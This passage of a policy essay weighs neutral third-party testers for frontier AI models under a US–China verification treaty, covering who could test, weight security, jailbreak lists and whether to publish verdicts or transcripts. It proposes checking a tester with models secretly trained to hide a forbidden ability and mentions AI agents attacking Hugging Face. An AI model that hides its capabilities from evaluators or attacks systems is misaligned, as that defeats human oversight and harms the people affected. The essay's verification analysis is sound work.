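The most skilled candidates outside governments and AI companies are probably METR, Apollo Research and AVERI. METR, in California, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, and it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Apollo Research, in London, specializes in testing whether models deceive people. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, founded AVERI, the American institute that read Gemini's answers in Google's sealed test. All three started with money from donors.

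Outside testers depend on developers for access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave at least one tester access to the model with its filters switched off and to a version not trained to refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The longest continuous access any tester had before release was between two and three weeks. That is enough for a useful test, but OpenAI gives this access voluntarily and can withdraw it, so testers have a reason not to upset the company.

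Critics usually object that private evaluators are too close to the industry because staff move between the two. METR has responded by refusing payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. This policy addresses financial ties but not personal ones, and it doesn't change the fact that METR is American. An American court can order METR to hand over its files, and Chinese officials would assume that American intelligence could obtain them secretly. Private evaluators also lack the security to keep out a determined state.

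Private evaluators could still do part of the work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes outside tests that use the evaluator's own methods from reviews of how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow. A neutral tester could do such a review with much less access to the model, by checking the host's records and repeating a sample of its tests. Because the host would have done most of the testing itself, the review would be better at catching carelessness than cheating.

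The table gives a rough judgment of each candidate. It leaves out legal permission, because all of them would need it from both governments.

| Candidate | Acceptable to both? | Skill | Security against both | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Plausible | Growing | Unproven | Would have to buy them |
| Switzerland | Plausible | Good universities, little testing | Unproven, with a bad precedent | Ample |
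| New treaty body | Yes, if both help design it | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Network of AI institutes | Doubtful in Beijing | Strong | Weak, since members answer to governments | National ones |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Very doubtful in Washington | Unproven | Weak against China | Unproven |
| METR, Apollo, AVERI | Doubtful in Beijing | Strong | Weak | Mostly other people's |

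The most acceptable candidates are not the most skilled. A treaty body in Singapore or Geneva that hired people away from METR, AISI and the Chinese laboratories would come closest to being both acceptable and skilled. It should employ them directly, as UNMOVIC did, rather than borrow them. Such a body would take years to set up, and its American and Chinese employees would still be citizens of countries that might later ask them for favors.

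### Where each secret would go

A neutral tester would make the weights safer only if the weights stayed with the host. The rival would then have no connection to the host's machines and no staff in the building, which removes two good ways to steal the weights. If the tester held a copy, thieves would have a second place to steal them from. The tester might also hold the other side's weights, so one successful theft could yield both sets.

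The developer's methods would leak more slowly, because neutral inspectors would meet the host's engineers less often than permanent staff do, and their employer would have no competing model to improve. But inspectors would still learn some of those methods, and they would eventually look for other jobs. Any AI company would be keen to hire someone who had spent three years testing the best models of both countries, and that person would still remember what they had learned. Barring inspectors from working for a developer for a few years after they leave would help, but it would also make the job harder to fill.

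A neutral tester is most useful for hiding exactly how capable the model is. A rival that runs its own test sees the cost, the speed and every partial success. A neutral tester can see all that and report only whether the model crosses the threshold, though the rival still learns something from that verdict. The tester would also be the only organization that knew exactly how far ahead the leader was, and both states' intelligence services would want that information.

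A neutral tester would also be useful for finding weaknesses in the safeguards, because it has no reason to keep any of them secret from the host. It could report all of them to the host and none to the rival, which is roughly what AISI does for OpenAI. The host could never trust a rival's testers to do this. The tester should delete its list as soon as the host has fixed the flaws, because a list of working jailbreaks could be stolen, as Iran is accused of stealing documents from the IAEA.

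Dangerous outputs are the most awkward case. If a test turned up an unknown flaw in software that hospitals everywhere use, the tester would have to decide whom to tell. Telling the maker would protect the most people, but the host might prefer to keep the flaw for its own hackers. Telling only the host would give one government a weapon against everyone else. A rival that ran the test would keep the flaw for itself. With a neutral tester, the treaty needs a rule for this, and the sensible one is probably to tell the maker at once. Testing on simulated networks would avoid most of the difficulty because there would be no real flaws to find.

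A neutral tester's questions would be safer from the rival's spies only if neither state had to contribute its best ones. The tester could write its own questions on cyberattacks. For nuclear and biological weapons, it might need help from both governments, and each would worry about the other learning which questions it had contributed.

### A verdict or the evidence

A tester who reports only "pass" or "fail" protects the host much better than one who also publishes the transcripts, but the verdict alone may not persuade the state that made the accusation.

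Suppose Washington is 80% sure that a Chinese model crosses a red line. It thinks the neutral tester would catch such a model 70% of the time and would never fail an innocent one. The tester reports a pass. Washington should now put the chance of a violation at

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 55%.

It would still think China was more likely guilty than not. If it could see how good the test was, and concluded that the tester would have caught a violation 95% of the time, the figure would fall to

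0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) ≈ 17%.

The numbers are invented, but the same thing happened in Iraq. The American and British governments were confident that Saddam Hussein had banned weapons, and they treated UNMOVIC's failure to find any as a sign that he had hidden them well. More evidence that he had none might not have changed their minds, since both had other reasons for war, but it would have made their position harder to defend.

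The evidence needed after a pass, however, poses limited risk because it consists mainly of failed attempts, which contain no working attack. A rival could still learn something from the model's reasoning. After a fail, the transcript contains a working attack, but the accuser already believes the verdict and does not need to see it. The host is more likely to object, and the tester can show it the transcript without revealing anything to the rival. Other governments might want proof before imposing sanctions, and the tester would have to refuse or show them an edited version.

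The IAEA's reports on Iran show the risk of sharing findings too widely. They are formally confidential, but they go to a board of 35 countries, and journalists regularly obtain them. A tester of AI models would need to share its findings with far fewer people. Two or three experts from the accusing state could read the transcripts in the tester's building and leave without notes. The host could first ask to remove passages, as it does under managed access, and the tester could tell the accusing state how much had been removed.

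The tester could also prove its skill without revealing the host's secrets. Each state would secretly prepare several open-weight models, some harmless and some trained to have a forbidden ability and hide it. The tester would have to say which were which. If it caught 19 out of 20 doctored models, Washington would have a good reason to use the 95% figure in the calculation above without reading any of the Chinese model's output. The inspectors in the Trilateral Initiative planned to check their plutonium detector in much the same way.

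This check would be weakest for a closed model much stronger than any open one, because a stronger model may hide an ability better. It also wouldn't satisfy an accuser who suspects the tester of taking bribes. Harack and colleagues discuss a version of that worry for confidential tests under the heading "Who watches the watchers?" Dong proposes building technical tools that reduce the need for political trust instead of waiting for it. A sealed test that both states had checked would leave a neutral tester with fewer secrets to betray, although someone would still have to write the questions and judge the answers.
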